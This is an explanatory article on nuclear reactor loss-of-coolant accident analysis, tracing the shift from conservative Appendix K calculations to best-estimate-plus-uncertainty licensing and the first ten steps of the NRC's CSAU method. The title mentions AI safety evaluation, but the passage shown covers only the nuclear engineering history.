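# Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty licensing of nuclear reactors, the CSAU method, and what expert ranking of phenomena could offer AI safety evaluation

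## What is a loss-of-coolant accident, and how is one calculated?

Best-estimate-plus-uncertainty (BEPU) licensing is a way of showing that a nuclear reactor would come through a serious accident without dangerous damage to its fuel. An engineer calculates the accident as realistically as current knowledge allows, estimates how far the calculation could be wrong, and compares the result, including that error, with a legal limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has allowed this since 1988. Before then, every plant owner had to use certain deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. The NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) method to show how an engineer could quantify the error. The method relies on experts to rank the physical processes that matter most. Evaluators of frontier AI systems also have to judge events they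 cannot safely stage, and a similar ranking might help them organise their evidence.

Nuclear engineers worked the method out on one accident in particular, the sudden loss of the water that cools the core.

### The accident

A pressurized-water reactor heats water under such high pressure that it does not boil. Pumps drive the water up through the core, where uranium oxide pellets sit inside thin zirconium alloy tubes (the cladding). The hot water leaves through a pipe (the hot leg), transfers its heat in a steam generator, and returns through another pipe (the cold leg). In the reactor vessel, it flows down a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the core (the downcomer) to a space at the bottom (the lower plenum), then up into the core again. According to Thermopedia, an online encyclopedia of heat transfer, the circuit runs at about 15.5 MPa, roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure,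 and at up to 320 °C. A modern plant with four such loops holds about 250,000 kg of water.

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is a pipe break that lets water out faster than the plant's ordinary make-up system can replace it. The worst case that US regulators ask plant owners to consider is a clean break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends. In a four-loop plant, each opening is about 0.75 m². Small breaks are much more likely, but a large break in a cold leg is the classic test of the emergency cooling system. The accident that follows such a break has three phases.

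**Blowdown** lasts about 25 seconds. In less than a second the pressure drops to about 11 MPa, the pressure at which the hottest water starts to boil, and the fuel rods are dry within the first second. After the initial drop, the pressure falls only as fast as the mixture of steam and water can flow out through the break. About 70% of the coolant would still be liquid at the end of blowdown, enough to cover the core if it stayed in the circuit, but boiling throughout the circuit produces fast steam that sweeps most of the liquid out through the break.

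Their temperature then climbs for two reasons. In normal operation the middle of a fuel pellet is far hotter than the cladding around it. When cooling is lost, this stored heat spreads outwards and evens out across the rod within a few seconds. The nuclear chain reaction stops almost at once, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep releasing decay heat, which alone could raise the cladding temperature by a few tens of degrees per second. With no cooling, the cladding would pass 1200 °C before blowdown ended. But the pumps keep turning for a while under their own inertia and push some water back into the core, and the escaping steam and water carry off about half of the heat even in the parts that stay dry. Engineers first saw in LOFT, an American test reactor, how much this early cooling helps. In its report on the large-break tests there, the NRC described the quenching of fuel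 during blowdown as one of the most important phenomena in the accident, because it removes a large part of the stored heat.

**Refill** is the period when the emergency core cooling system fills the bottom of the vessel. The first water comes from accumulators, large tanks at about 4 MPa that empty into the cold legs by themselves once the circuit pressure falls below theirs. They start before blowdown is over, so steam rushing up the downcomer carries some of their water straight out of the break, an effect called downcomer bypass. Once blowdown ends, the lower plenum takes about 10 seconds to fill. Meanwhile the core, surrounded mostly by steam, keeps heating up.

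**Reflood** begins when water reaches the bottom of the fuel rods. A quench front, the line below which water wets the cladding again, climbs the rods. The accumulators run dry when about a quarter of the core is under water, and pumps then keep water flowing in at a few centimetres per second. The cladding is hottest near the top of the core, where its temperature keeps rising until steam and droplets from below cool it enough to reverse the rise. Steam also slows reflood, an effect called steam binding. To reach the break, steam from the core has to travel round the circuit and through a steam generator, where droplets in it boil, and the resulting back-pressure resists the incoming water. Water has to build up in the downcomer until its weight overcomes that pressure. Safety analyses put the end of reflood at 150 to 300 seconds after the break, according to Thermopedia, too soon for any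 operator to step in.

### The limits

US law sets five criteria for the emergency cooling system, all of them about what a calculation of the accident must show. As they stood in July 2026 in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, they were:

- The peak cladding temperature must not exceed 2200 °F (1204 °C).
- Oxidation must nowhere use up more than 17% of the cladding's thickness.
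- Hydrogen from the reaction of cladding with water or steam must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can still cool.
- After the emergency system's initial success, the core must stay at an acceptably low temperature, and the plant must go on removing decay heat for as long as the long-lived radioactivity requires.

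Steam oxidizes hot zirconium, which makes the metal brittle and releases hydrogen and more heat. Accounts differ on how close the 2200 °F limit is to the temperature at which this reaction runs away. Thermopedia puts that temperature at about 1200 °C, the limit itself, while the lecture slides in Imperial College London's *Loss of coolant accident (LOCA) phenomena* give 1550–1650 °C as the range in which the reaction may sustain itself. In either case, exceeding the limit does not mean that the core melts. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026), regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for the requirement that the core keep a coolable shape, since a temperature is much easier to calculate than the state of tens of thousands of damaged rods.

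Analysts usually use peak cladding temperature as a proxy for the other criteria. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988) evaluated only this criterion in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, the first overview of CSAU. They argued that this was enough as long as the temperature, with its uncertainty added, stayed below the level at which cladding starts to oxidise and give off hydrogen.

### What a system code calculates

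The temperature comes from a system code, a program such as TRAC or RELAP5 that simulates the whole plant. The analyst first divides the pipes and vessels into cells, a step known as nodalization. A cell in the reactor vessel may be a metre across. The code then moves forward in small steps of time, and at each step it balances the mass, momentum and energy in every cell. The more advanced codes keep separate accounts for water and for steam. For the mass of steam in a pipe the balance reads

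∂(αρ)/∂t + ∂(αρv)/∂z = Γ

where α is the fraction of the space that steam fills, ρ its density, v its velocity along the pipe (the direction z), and Γ the mass of water that turns to steam per second in each unit of volume. The left side adds up the steam that collects at a point and the steam that flows away from it, and the right side is the source.

Conservation of mass requires the steam to gain the mass that the water loses, but it doesn't determine Γ, the rate at which the water boils. That rate depends on the bubbles, droplets and films where water and steam meet, which are far smaller than a cell and so are lost in the averaging. The code must therefore include a separate formula to account for their effect. Such formulas are called closure relations, and a code contains many of them, for friction at walls, drag between steam and water, and heat transfer in each flow pattern.

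Heat transfer from a dry fuel rod to the steam flowing past it is a fairly simple case. The heat that leaves each square metre of cladding is h × (cladding temperature − steam temperature), and the code has to find h, the heat-transfer coefficient. For turbulent steam, the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), its guidance on realistic calculations, accepts a formula of the type

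Nu = A × Re^m × Pr^n

The Nusselt number, Nu, is a dimensionless form of h, equal to h times the width of the flow channel divided by the thermal conductivity of the steam. The Reynolds number, Re, compares the momentum of the flow with its viscosity. The Prandtl number, Pr, depends only on the fluid and compares how readily momentum and heat spread through it. Theory suggests using these three groups, and A, m and n come from fitting a curve to measurements. The best-known version, the Dittus–Boelter correlation for a fluid being heated in a plain round tube, has A = 0.023, m = 0.8 and n = 0.4. With these values, doubling the speed of the steam multiplies h by 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

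Steam in a core flows between bundled rods, so the NRC lets analysts change the three constants, or make them depend on other variables, if they can justify the result with suitable data. For such data, it pointed to heated-bundle experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and to the FLECHT-SEASET test series. It also asked analysts to state the formula's bias, its uncertainty and the range of conditions it covers, and to use another method below a Reynolds number of about 2000, where the flow is no longer turbulent.

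Textbooks usually give errors of up to about 25% for the formula, even in a plain tube. If the cladding in a real accident were 500 °C hotter than the steam, a formula that overstated h by 25% would give a difference of only 400 °C for the same flow of heat, making the calculated peak 100 °C too low. The harder cases involve water and steam together. For these, the code uses a map of flow patterns to choose its formulas. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2016) noted that these maps hold only for steady or nearly steady flow, but the flow in a blowdown is far from steady.

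The cells also introduce errors. The NRC warned that near the break and where emergency water enters, the results often depend heavily on how the analyst has drawn the cells. Using finer cells may not fix this, because the closure relations describe averages over a region of some size.

### Tests, and the problem of size

Nobody can check these calculations by breaking a pipe in a full-size power reactor, and building a non-nuclear replica with the same size, pressure and power is impractical. Operating plants do supply some data from start-up tests and unplanned events. Mascari, D'Auria and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *OECD/NEA/CSNI state-of-the-art report on scaling in system thermal-hydraulics* that these data are free of any scaling problem but are scarce, mostly proprietary, and come from plants with few instruments in the right places.

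So engineers rely on experiments that each leave something out. A separate-effects test isolates one phenomenon or component, such as flow through a break or the reflooding of a bundle of rods, under conditions that the experimenters set. It supplies data for closure relations and can sometimes be done at full scale. An integral-effects test reproduces the whole accident in a scaled-down plant with its own loops, pumps and emergency cooling, so that all the phenomena interact. Its measurements do not carry over directly to a power reactor and serve mainly to show what happens in an accident and to check the codes.

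| Facility | Kind of test | Size against a full plant | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOFT (US) | integral | about 1:60 by power | nuclear, 50 MW |
| Semiscale (US) | integral | about 1:1600 by volume | electric |
| LOBI (Italy) | integral | 1:712 by volume | electric |
| LSTF (Japan) | integral | 1:48 by volume | electric |
| UPTF (Germany) | separate-effects | full-size | none; injected steam takes its place |

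According to WorldWideScience's *LOFT/L3-, Loss of Fluid Test, 7. NRC L3 Small Break LOCA Experiment*, the figure for LOFT is the ratio of its core to a typical 3000 MW core, and LOFT's designers used that ratio to set volumes and flow areas wherever they could. Mascari and colleagues give 1:1570 for Semiscale and describe it as a ratio to LOFT, but it makes sense only as a ratio to a full-size plant, because Semiscale ran at 1.44 MW in one of its tests, about one thirty-fifth of LOFT's power.

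A small plant cannot behave exactly like a large one because it cannot match all the ratios that govern flow. If a model is one-tenth the size of the reactor in every direction and uses the same water at the same temperature and pressure, the water would have to move ten times as fast as in the reactor to match the Reynolds number, which is proportional to speed times size. The Froude number, speed squared divided by size and by the strength of gravity, affects whether water and steam separate into layers. Matching it would require the water to move at about a third of the reactor's speed. No speed satisfies both, and a real design has many more ratios to satisfy. One scaling method yields twelve for the downcomer alone.

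Designers therefore preserve the features that matter most in the accident they want to study and accept distortion elsewhere. Most of the integral facilities follow power-to-volume scaling, which cuts power and volume by the same factor, usually at full height, so that events take as long as they would in the plant and gravity drives the flow just as strongly. This makes everything tall and thin. If a pipe keeps its height but has 1/N of the volume, its diameter shrinks by a factor of √N and each litre of water touches √N times as much wall, or about 7 times as much at LSTF's scale and 27 times at LOBI's. The extra metal releases too much stored heat into the water, which matters in a short, violent accident, and loses too much heat to the room, which matters in a long one. Designers can partly compensate with insulation or heated walls, but they cannot make a thin vessel wide enough for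 steam to rise on one side of the downcomer while water falls on the other.

Some evidence suggests that these distortions are manageable. Matching tests of a small break at five facilities, scaled from 1:712 to 1:48, followed a similar overall course. OECD NEA also found that the accuracy of system codes may not depend on the size of the experiments used to check them. But even the 1:48 facility is much smaller than a power reactor, and a small break is less violent than a large one.

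Downcomer bypass, in which steam carries away emergency water, is the standard example of why results from small experiments may not apply to a full-size reactor. Mascari and colleagues concluded that larger vessels can have different flow patterns, which extrapolation from small vessels would not predict. This was one reason to build the full-size UPTF. In a joint programme on large-break accidents, documented by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS (2021), Germany paid for UPTF, Japan built and ran the Cylindrical Core Test Facility, and the United States supplied advanced instruments and checked TRAC against the results. A code whose formulas come from small tests can carry the distortions of those tests into its predictions for a plant, and the team that demonstrated CSAU found a scaling error in TRAC.

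## Why did regulators allow realistic calculations in place of deliberately pessimistic ones?

In 1973 nobody could say with much confidence how well emergency cooling would work in a real accident. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated American reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, held long public hearings on the question that year. Its staff proposed a rule in the *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), and the final rule followed in January 1974. One part set limits on temperature, oxidation and hydrogen. The other part, Appendix K, prescribed how analysts had to calculate the accident, often requiring them to assume something worse than they expected.

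### What Appendix K demanded

The NRC counts about 40 required or acceptable features in Appendix K. The appendix is still in force, and eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50—ECCS Evaluation Models* gives the text as of August 2026 (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system). The analyst normally starts with a reactor that has run continuously at 102% of its licensed power, with the extra 2% allowing for instrument error. The analyst assumes that power is as concentrated in the hottest fuel as the plant's operating rules permit, and must also assume the most damaging single failure of emergency equipment.

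These assumptions affected daily operation mainly by limiting how much power the hottest fuel could produce. Kessler and Fader (1977), reporting a calculation done at the reactor vendor Combustion Engineering, described how this limit was set. The analyst adjusted the power at the hottest spot in the core until the Appendix K calculation gave a peak temperature of about 2200 °F, and that power became the operating limit. Any assumption that raised the calculated temperature therefore lowered the power the hottest fuel could produce.

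The best-known pessimistic requirement concerns decay heat. Appendix K requires analysts to multiply the values in a 1971 draft standard by 1.2, and to assume the fuel has been in the reactor for an infinite time, so that fission products have built up as far as they can. If decay heat were the only heat source, an operator would have to cut the hottest rod's power by about 17% to cancel the 20% excess. The excess matters most late in the accident, when the rods have been heating up for a minute or more.

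Another rule covers downcomer bypass. For a break in a cold leg, the analyst has to subtract all the emergency water injected before the bypass ends, even though some of it would reach the lower plenum at the bottom of the vessel. The calculated refill then starts with less water in the vessel, and water takes longer to reach the core. A designer had to provide enough accumulator water to fill the lower plenum after this subtraction.

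Appendix K also forbids calculations from assuming a return to nucleate boiling during blowdown. Nucleate boiling, in which bubbles form on a wet surface, removes heat very effectively. Once a spot on the cladding has dried out, the calculation must treat it as dry until reflood, even where the calculated conditions would justify rewetting. This rules out the early quenching that engineers saw at LOFT, so in the calculation most of the stored heat stays in the rod. The prohibition favoured fuel with little stored heat, which meant running the hottest rods at lower power or spreading the power over more and thinner rods.

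If water rises through the core at less than one inch (2.5 cm) per second during reflood, the analyst must count only cooling by steam, not by droplets, and allow for swollen cladding that narrows the channels. The pumps do not refill the core much faster than this, so a plant could easily fall below the threshold. This pushed plants toward larger emergency pumps and faster-starting diesel generators to power them.

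Boyack and colleagues listed all four prescriptions, along with the rules on stored heat and pumps, among those that significantly affected the design and operation of pressurized-water reactors. The NRC later considered deleting two of them, as its *Return to Nucleate Boiling During Blowdown and Steam Cooling Restriction* describes, but both were still in the text in August 2026.

### How pessimistic was it?

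In 1977 an analyst at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory tried to find out. Boyack and colleagues summarised the study, which started from a full calculation under Appendix K conditions, removed selected pessimistic assumptions one at a time, and recalculated the accident after each step. The order was:

1. the reaction of cladding with steam, for which Appendix K prescribes an old formula and assumes that the steam never runs short;
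2. decay heat;
3. emergency water bypass;
4. de-entrainment in the upper plenum, the space above the core, where droplets carried up by steam can settle out;
5. separation of water from steam in the upper plenum, with the water falling back into the core.

Together these changes lowered the peak temperature during reflood by about 700 °F (390 °C). The blowdown peak hardly changed, which makes sense because most of these effects need time to build up or only start after blowdown. The total is more informative than the share of any one step, because each share depends on the order of the steps. For example, cladding reacts with steam faster as it gets hotter, so removing this reaction first, from the hottest version of the accident, has a larger effect than removing it last.

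Kessler and Fader reported a larger difference in July of the same year. They compared an Appendix K calculation for Combustion Engineering's System 80 reactor with a "best-judgment" calculation at the same local power. The best-judgment calculation gave a peak cladding temperature 980 °F (544 °C) lower. At roughly 1220 °F, the cladding would be too cool to oxidise or burst. Lowering the local power to a level that still allowed full-power operation, though with less flexibility, reduced the peak by another 100 °F.

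However, the two studies changed different things. The Idaho analyst changed how the calculation treated physical processes. Combustion Engineering changed the assumed accident as well. It dropped the clean double-ended break, assumed that every active safety system worked, and let the coasting turbine power the coolant pumps through blowdown. The company also had a commercial interest in showing a large margin, and Kessler and Fader gave no statistical confidence for their result. Still, the NRC later found the same pattern when it compared approved licensing models with its own realistic codes. All of these comparisons are between calculations, so they depend on how well the realistic codes match experiments.

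### When pessimism changes direction

The pessimistic value can be hard to choose, because an assumption that makes one phase of the accident worse can make another milder. A high flow through the break drains the circuit faster, which is bad for the core during blowdown, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, so blowdown ends earlier and refill can begin. Analysts cannot tell in advance which effect will be larger. Appendix K therefore requires them to repeat the calculation with different values of the discharge coefficient, a factor that scales the flow through the break. They must use at least three values between 0.6 and 1.0, and if the cladding temperature is still rising as the coefficient approaches 0.6, they must try lower values until they find the maximum temperature.

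The coolant pumps pose a similar problem. A turning pump can push water into the core during blowdown, but a stationary one obstructs steam flowing to the break during reflood. For reflood, the analyst must assume that the pumps are locked if this gives the highest temperature, and that they spin freely otherwise.

The pessimistic assumption about pressure in the containment, the building around the reactor, depends on the question. An engineer checking whether the building will hold assumes a high pressure. For core cooling a low pressure is worse, because steam is then less dense and takes up more room on its way to the break, which increases steam binding. So when calculating core cooling, Appendix K requires the analyst to assume that all the equipment for reducing containment pressure works, although assuming that safety equipment works is usually optimistic.

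When there are only a few assumptions, an analyst can try every combination of their values. With 40 assumptions that can each take two values, there are about a trillion combinations, too many to try, so setting every assumption to its apparently pessimistic value does not guarantee the worst case.

Appendix K even contained an optimistic formula, the Dougall–Rohsenow correlation, which gives the heat transfer when a film of steam separates water from the cladding. The Atomic Energy Commission had listed it as acceptable, but later research showed that it overstated the cooling under some conditions. When the NRC revised the rule (Federal Register, 1988), it removed the formula from the list but let plants with approved models keep using it, because the other assumptions in those models more than made up for the error. That permission would end once changes to a model lowered its calculated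 peak cladding temperature by 50 °F or more.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of pessimistic calculations could point to that formula as a case where a large margin had covered a mistake no one knew about. But the NRC could show that the margin was large enough only by comparing the approved models with realistic calculations. Kessler and Fader had already noted in 1977 that no one had quantified the margin in licensing models.

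Regulators were also concerned that the pessimistic calculations gave a false picture of the accident. The NRC warned in the Federal Register that this could lead to poor designs and operating procedures. Accuracy mattered especially for small breaks, in which operators have time to act. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where water escaped through a stuck-open valve, the NRC asked the industry to make its small-break models more realistic. In its 1989 guide, the NRC also complained that Appendix K made regulators and engineers spend time on analyses whose assumptions they knew were unphysical, instead of on safety problems.

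Limiting power in the hottest fuel could make a different accident more likely. Neutrons make the reactor vessel's steel brittle, and a brittle vessel may crack when cold water hits it under pressure. Operators can protect the vessel by loading the core so that fewer neutrons reach its wall, but this concentrates power elsewhere in the core, so the Appendix K limit could restrict how far they went.

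Money was another reason. Westinghouse told the NRC that loss-of-coolant limits constrained most of its 47 operating plants. The NRC estimated that some plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs, and that a 5% increase in power would be worth $18 million to $127 million over time, depending on the plant.

The old method, however, was familiar and spared plant owners an uncertainty analysis. Of the 21 commenters who addressed the question, 17 wanted the NRC to allow existing Appendix K models indefinitely, mostly because the models were known to be conservative. The NRC agreed. One critic argued that the revision was illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and that there was nothing wrong with large conservatisms. The NRC replied that safety factors should shrink as uncertainty does, and that money spent on an unnecessary margin could improve safety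 elsewhere.

That reply depends on research having found the uncertainties that matter. The same critic objected that full-scale data on emergency water bypass were not yet available, and the NRC could cite only one completed full-scale test, which had shown more margin than the small-scale tests. The NRC accepted that plants might use the new calculations to justify smaller or fewer emergency systems, and that the net effect on safety would vary from plant to plant. Its main reassurance was that large breaks are so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on public risk. This is a good reason to think the change did little harm, but it also means better analysis of large breaks could not make the public much safer.

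### What the 1988 rule says

The NRC allowed realistic models in stages, starting in 1983 with anything that Appendix K did not require. General Electric obtained approval for such a method for boiling-water reactors in 1985. According to NRC's *Item C-5*, the agency also accepted the use of a newer 1979 decay-heat standard to relax conservative assumptions that the law did not require.

In the full revision, the NRC allowed realistic models, kept the 2200 °F and 17% limits, and required each analyst to work out the uncertainty. It had also considered lowering the limits to leave room for error, which would have applied the same allowance to every plant, however good its calculation. The NRC proposed the rule in March 1987, approved the final version in August 1988 and published it on 16 September. Under the revised rule, analysts must compare their model with experiments, identify the uncertainties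 in the method and its inputs, and account for them so that "there is a high level of probability that the criteria would not be exceeded". Plant owners may still use Appendix K instead.

The rule does not define "high level of probability". In the accompanying notice, the NRC pointed to the 95th percentile, which it had accepted under the 1983 approach, and acknowledged that the calculations were too complex for fully rigorous mathematics. Outside reviewers generally favoured CSAU, the NRC's own uncertainty method. But the developers had not yet applied it to small breaks or to reflood, and some reviewers doubted that they could. The NRC went ahead with the rule anyway, because plant owners were free to use other methods.

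The revision also covers errors that analysts find later. Plant owners must report an error or change within 30 days if it moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 °F, and once a year if the effect is smaller. They must add up the sizes of the changes regardless of direction, because large errors either way cast doubt on the model. Corrections of +40 °F and −40 °F therefore count as 80 °F.

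### What Regulatory Guide 1.157 asks for

In May 1989 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.157, a non-binding description of one acceptable way to follow the rule. It reverses the approach of Appendix K by recommending that a model predict the average of the experimental data, not a boundary that the data stay within. If a model leaves out a phenomenon, the analyst should normally count the omission as uncertainty and not bias the result to compensate. The analyst also does not have to combine conditions that cannot occur together, such as the uneven power of fresh fuel and the decay heat of old fuel.

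The analyst may keep some pessimistic assumptions where they hardly affect the result, where only an upper bound can be established, or where the application does not need full realism. But the calculation must still resemble the real accident.

The guide distinguishes code uncertainty from overall uncertainty. Code uncertainty comes from the models and the numerical method, and analysts estimate it by comparing calculations with separate-effects and integral tests at several scales. Overall uncertainty also includes uncertainty from the state of the plant, the behaviour of the fuel (which electrically heated facilities cannot reproduce) and other sources that the tests do not cover. Analysts should check quantities other than peak temperature, in case two errors cancel.

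The NRC chose the 95% probability level mainly because it already used that level elsewhere in thermal hydraulics. If analysts can justify a normal distribution, they may add two standard deviations to the mean. The exact 95th percentile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 200 °F the simpler rule gives a result about 70 °F higher. The NRC meant this extra margin to cover doubts about the shape of the distribution, so it did not require a separate statement of confidence.

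### Four ways to combine codes and assumptions

Other countries faced the same choice. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that publishes nuclear safety standards, recognises several combinations of realistic and pessimistic ingredients. Sollima (2008), in *Framework and Strategies for the Introduction of Best Estimate Models*, noted that its standards recommend realistic codes and inputs with an uncertainty evaluation as one option among others. Menzel, Sabundjian and colleagues (2016), in *Application of Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty (BEPU) Methodology*, set out four:

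| Option | Code | Which safety systems work | Starting and boundary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conservative | conservative | conservative assumptions | conservative |
| 2. Combined | realistic | conservative assumptions | conservative |
| 3. Best estimate plus uncertainty | realistic | conservative assumptions | realistic with uncertainty, some at their least favourable values |
| 4. Risk-informed | realistic | taken from a probabilistic safety analysis | realistic with uncertainty |

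Appendix K falls under option 1, and the realistic approach allowed in 1988 falls under option 3. Option 2 does not require a full uncertainty study, but it relies on pessimistic inputs to cover any errors in the code.

Even in option 3, the NRC requires analysts to assume a single failure in the emergency systems and to consider the accident with and without power from outside the plant. Combustion Engineering's margin was so large partly because its engineers had assumed that all the active safety systems would work. Option 4 would replace the required failure with estimates of how often each system fails.

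## How did the 1989 CSAU demonstration decide what to model and how to check the code?

The 1988 rule let plant owners choose their own uncertainty method, so the NRC needed a worked example and a way to judge what the owners submitted. It had commissioned the Technical Program Group to develop one in the mid-1980s, according to *Realistic Large Break LOCA Methodology* (Carlson, 2003), which presents the method that the reactor vendor Framatome later built on CSAU.

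The group's overview paper had ten authors, who came from three national laboratories (Los Alamos, Idaho and Brookhaven), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the NRC and an engineering firm, S. Levy, Inc. Carlson described the group as having no one from industry, which must mean no one from the reactor vendors or plant owners that would have to satisfy the regulator.

Besides showing that the method was feasible, Boyack and colleagues aimed to develop "an audit tool" and to give the NRC enough experience to audit what licensees submitted. These two aims explain why CSAU fixes the order of the work and leaves most techniques open. Whatever mathematics a vendor uses, a reviewer can ask how the vendor handled each step and on what evidence. The group also recorded the approaches that had failed, to help anyone who wanted to try a different route. They published the full account, with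 17 appendices, in December 1989.

CSAU has 14 steps. In steps 1 to 6, the analyst works out what a code must be able to do to model the accident and whether the chosen code can do it. Steps 7 to 10 measure the code's errors, and steps 11 to 14 combine them into a statement about the peak cladding temperature.

### Choosing the accident and the phenomena (steps 1 to 3)

The analyst begins by specifying one accident (step 1) and one plant (step 2). Boyack and colleagues chose a large break in a cold leg of a Westinghouse four-loop plant with 17 × 17 fuel assemblies. They insisted on specifying both because the processes that matter change from one accident to another. A code that can model the violent emptying of the circuit in a large break may do badly on a small break, where water and steam have time to separate, so the uncertainty calculated for one case is little guide to the next.

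Step 3 produces the phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). Many processes occur in a large break, and quantifying the uncertainty of each would have cost far too much. The group went through the plant component by component, from the fuel rods to the break, and identified more than forty phenomena. Experts then ranked them by their influence on peak cladding temperature, using a formal procedure for turning judgements into weights. Six came out on top:

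- **Break flow**, which determines how fast the circuit drains and loses pressure.
- **Stored energy and fuel response**, meaning the heat in the pellets when the pipe breaks and how quickly it reaches the cladding.
- **Two-phase pump flow.** A pump designed for water pushes much less effectively once steam enters it, which changes how much coolant moves through the core during blowdown.
- **Steam binding**, the back-pressure that slows reflood.
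- **Emergency-water bypass**, in which steam carries the injected water out of the break.
- **Non-condensable gas.** Nitrogen under pressure drives the water out of the accumulators, and some of it dissolves in that water. It comes out of solution as the pressure falls and, unlike steam, cannot condense.

Everything after step 3 depends on this list. If the experts had overlooked something important, the group would have had only a limited chance of noticing in the later steps.

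### Freezing and documenting the code (steps 4 to 6)

In step 4 the group selected TRAC-PF1/MOD1, version 14.3, and froze it so that nobody could change the code during the evaluation. Developers keep revising system codes, and an error measured on one version may not apply to the next.

TRAC's history illustrates the danger. *Comparison of TRAC-PD2 calculations to emergency-core-coolant bypass data* checked an earlier version against downcomer tests at 2/15 scale. That version tended to underestimate how much steam it takes to keep water out of the downcomer, so it held water back too easily. At the same scale, version 14.3 on average let water through too fast. This comparison is rough because the two studies measured the error in different ways.

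Freezing a code also preserves its mistakes. Version 14.3 overstated cooling because of an error in how its programmers had implemented the Forslund–Rohsenow correlation, a formula for heat transfer from dry cladding to steam carrying droplets. Fixing the error would have created a new version, and the group would have had to repeat its comparisons with experiments. Instead, the group left the error in and added an estimate of its effect to the calculated temperature. For the last temperature peak in reflood, this correction was 160 °F (89 °C), the largest of the separate corrections. Boyack and colleagues pointed out that better models would remove the need for such corrections, which gives a vendor a reason to fix its code before freezing it.

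Step 5 concerns the code's documentation, which includes a user manual, reports of earlier tests and a new kind of document that the NRC had asked its contractors to write for each realistic code. For each closure relation, as the programmers implemented it, this document describes where the formula came from, which data support it, how accurate it is, how well it scales up and whether it applies to conditions in a power plant. Without this record, a reviewer could see a formula in the code and not know that it had been fitted to data from a narrow tube at low pressure. TRAC's version was still a draft in October 1988, when the group presented its overview.

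In step 6 the group compared what the code needed to model for the accident with what it could model. It looked for the quantities in TRAC that represent each of the six phenomena, and found nine for stored energy and fuel response alone. For non-condensable gas, the group found that TRAC could follow the nitrogen above the water in the accumulators but had no model for the dissolved nitrogen.

Bypass was a subtler problem, because TRAC had plenty of formulas for it. In *Bias in Peak Clad Temperature Predictions Due to Uncertainties in Modeling*, Rohatgi, Neymotin and colleagues (1990) counted seven sets, including formulas for the friction between steam and water, their contact area, and the tearing of droplets from the water. They judged five sets important, but none of the five was based on data relevant to a power plant.

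The group still declared TRAC applicable to the accident, which in practice meant that it expected to measure or bound each weakness.

### Tests and cells (steps 7 and 8)

Step 7 is the choice of experiments, known as the assessment matrix. It has to cover the dominant phenomena from step 3 and any weakness from step 6.

Boyack and colleagues relied mainly on separate-effects tests, because they could turn the data directly into error ranges for individual parameters. Analysts had also already run TRAC against integral tests of large breaks in Semiscale, LOFT and two Japanese facilities, the Cylindrical Core Test Facility and the Slab Core Test Facility. The NRC used the slab facility mainly to study how flow varies across a core as well as along it. Since TRAC's errors in a small facility do not transfer directly to a full-size plant, Boyack and colleagues used these comparisons only as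 a check. If the uncertainty calculated for the plant differed greatly in size or trend from the errors in the facilities, something had probably gone wrong.

Framatome later weighted its evidence the same way. Carlson reported that Framatome's matrix contained 130 tests from 15 separate-effects facilities and only 6 tests from 2 integral ones.

Step 8 is nodalization, the division of the modeled system into cells. Finer cells capture more detail but make each run slower, and the group chose how fine to make them partly from past experience. It then required analysts to use the same nodalization for the experiments as for the plant, because an error measured with one arrangement of cells may not apply to another. When the arrangement stays the same, the measured error already includes any error the cells introduce.

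The rule works best for full-size tests, where the cells can have the same dimensions as in the plant. In a vessel one-fifteenth as wide, the analyst can keep the pattern of cells, but each cell has to be smaller.

### From nine fuel parameters to five (step 9)

In step 9 the analyst runs the frozen code on the chosen experiments and expresses the differences from the measurements as a bias (the average error) and a spread around it. The group then had to vary each uncertain parameter in calculations of the whole plant, so dropping a parameter greatly reduced the computing needed. Trying every combination of three values per parameter takes 19,683 runs for nine parameters and 243 for five.

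Wherever it could, the group cut the list without running TRAC. For the fuel, Brookhaven National Laboratory developed a closed-form model of a single rod, meaning a set of equations that an engineer can solve directly. A calculation with textbook formulas and typical values shows why this works. In normal operation a pellet's average temperature exceeds the temperature of its own surface by

q / (8πk)

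where q is the power produced per metre of rod and k is the fuel's thermal conductivity. With q at 30 kW per metre and k at 3 W/(m·K), the difference is about 400 °C. Heat then crosses the thin gap between pellet and cladding, which adds

q / (2πrh)

where r is the pellet's radius and h the gap conductance, a measure of how easily heat crosses the gap. For a radius of 4.1 mm and a conductance of 6000 W/(m²·K), this is about 190 °C. The cladding itself adds only about 40 °C. A 10% error in the fuel's conductivity therefore changes the pellet's temperature by about 40 °C, but the same error in the cladding's conductivity changes it by only 4 °C. An analyst can safely fix the second at its best value.

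Boyack and colleagues kept five parameters for the fuel. The fuel's conductivity, the gap conductance and the peaking factor govern the stored heat. The peaking factor is the ratio of power at the hottest spot to the average, and it enters both formulas through q. The heat-transfer coefficient at the cladding surface matters most after the rod dries out, when steam carries heat away much more slowly than water did. The fifth parameter is T_min, the minimum temperature for film boiling. Above it a layer of steam keeps water off the cladding, and below it water can wet the metal again. The rod model left four of the original nine, and the group added T_min.

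Break flow and pump behaviour brought the number of parameters to vary for the blowdown peak to seven. Where no simple model was adequate, the group compared TRAC runs with test data to find a range for each parameter.

### An error that changes sign with size (step 10)

Step 10 tests whether the code's error depends on the size of the experiment. For emergency-water bypass it did, and even the direction of the error changed with size.

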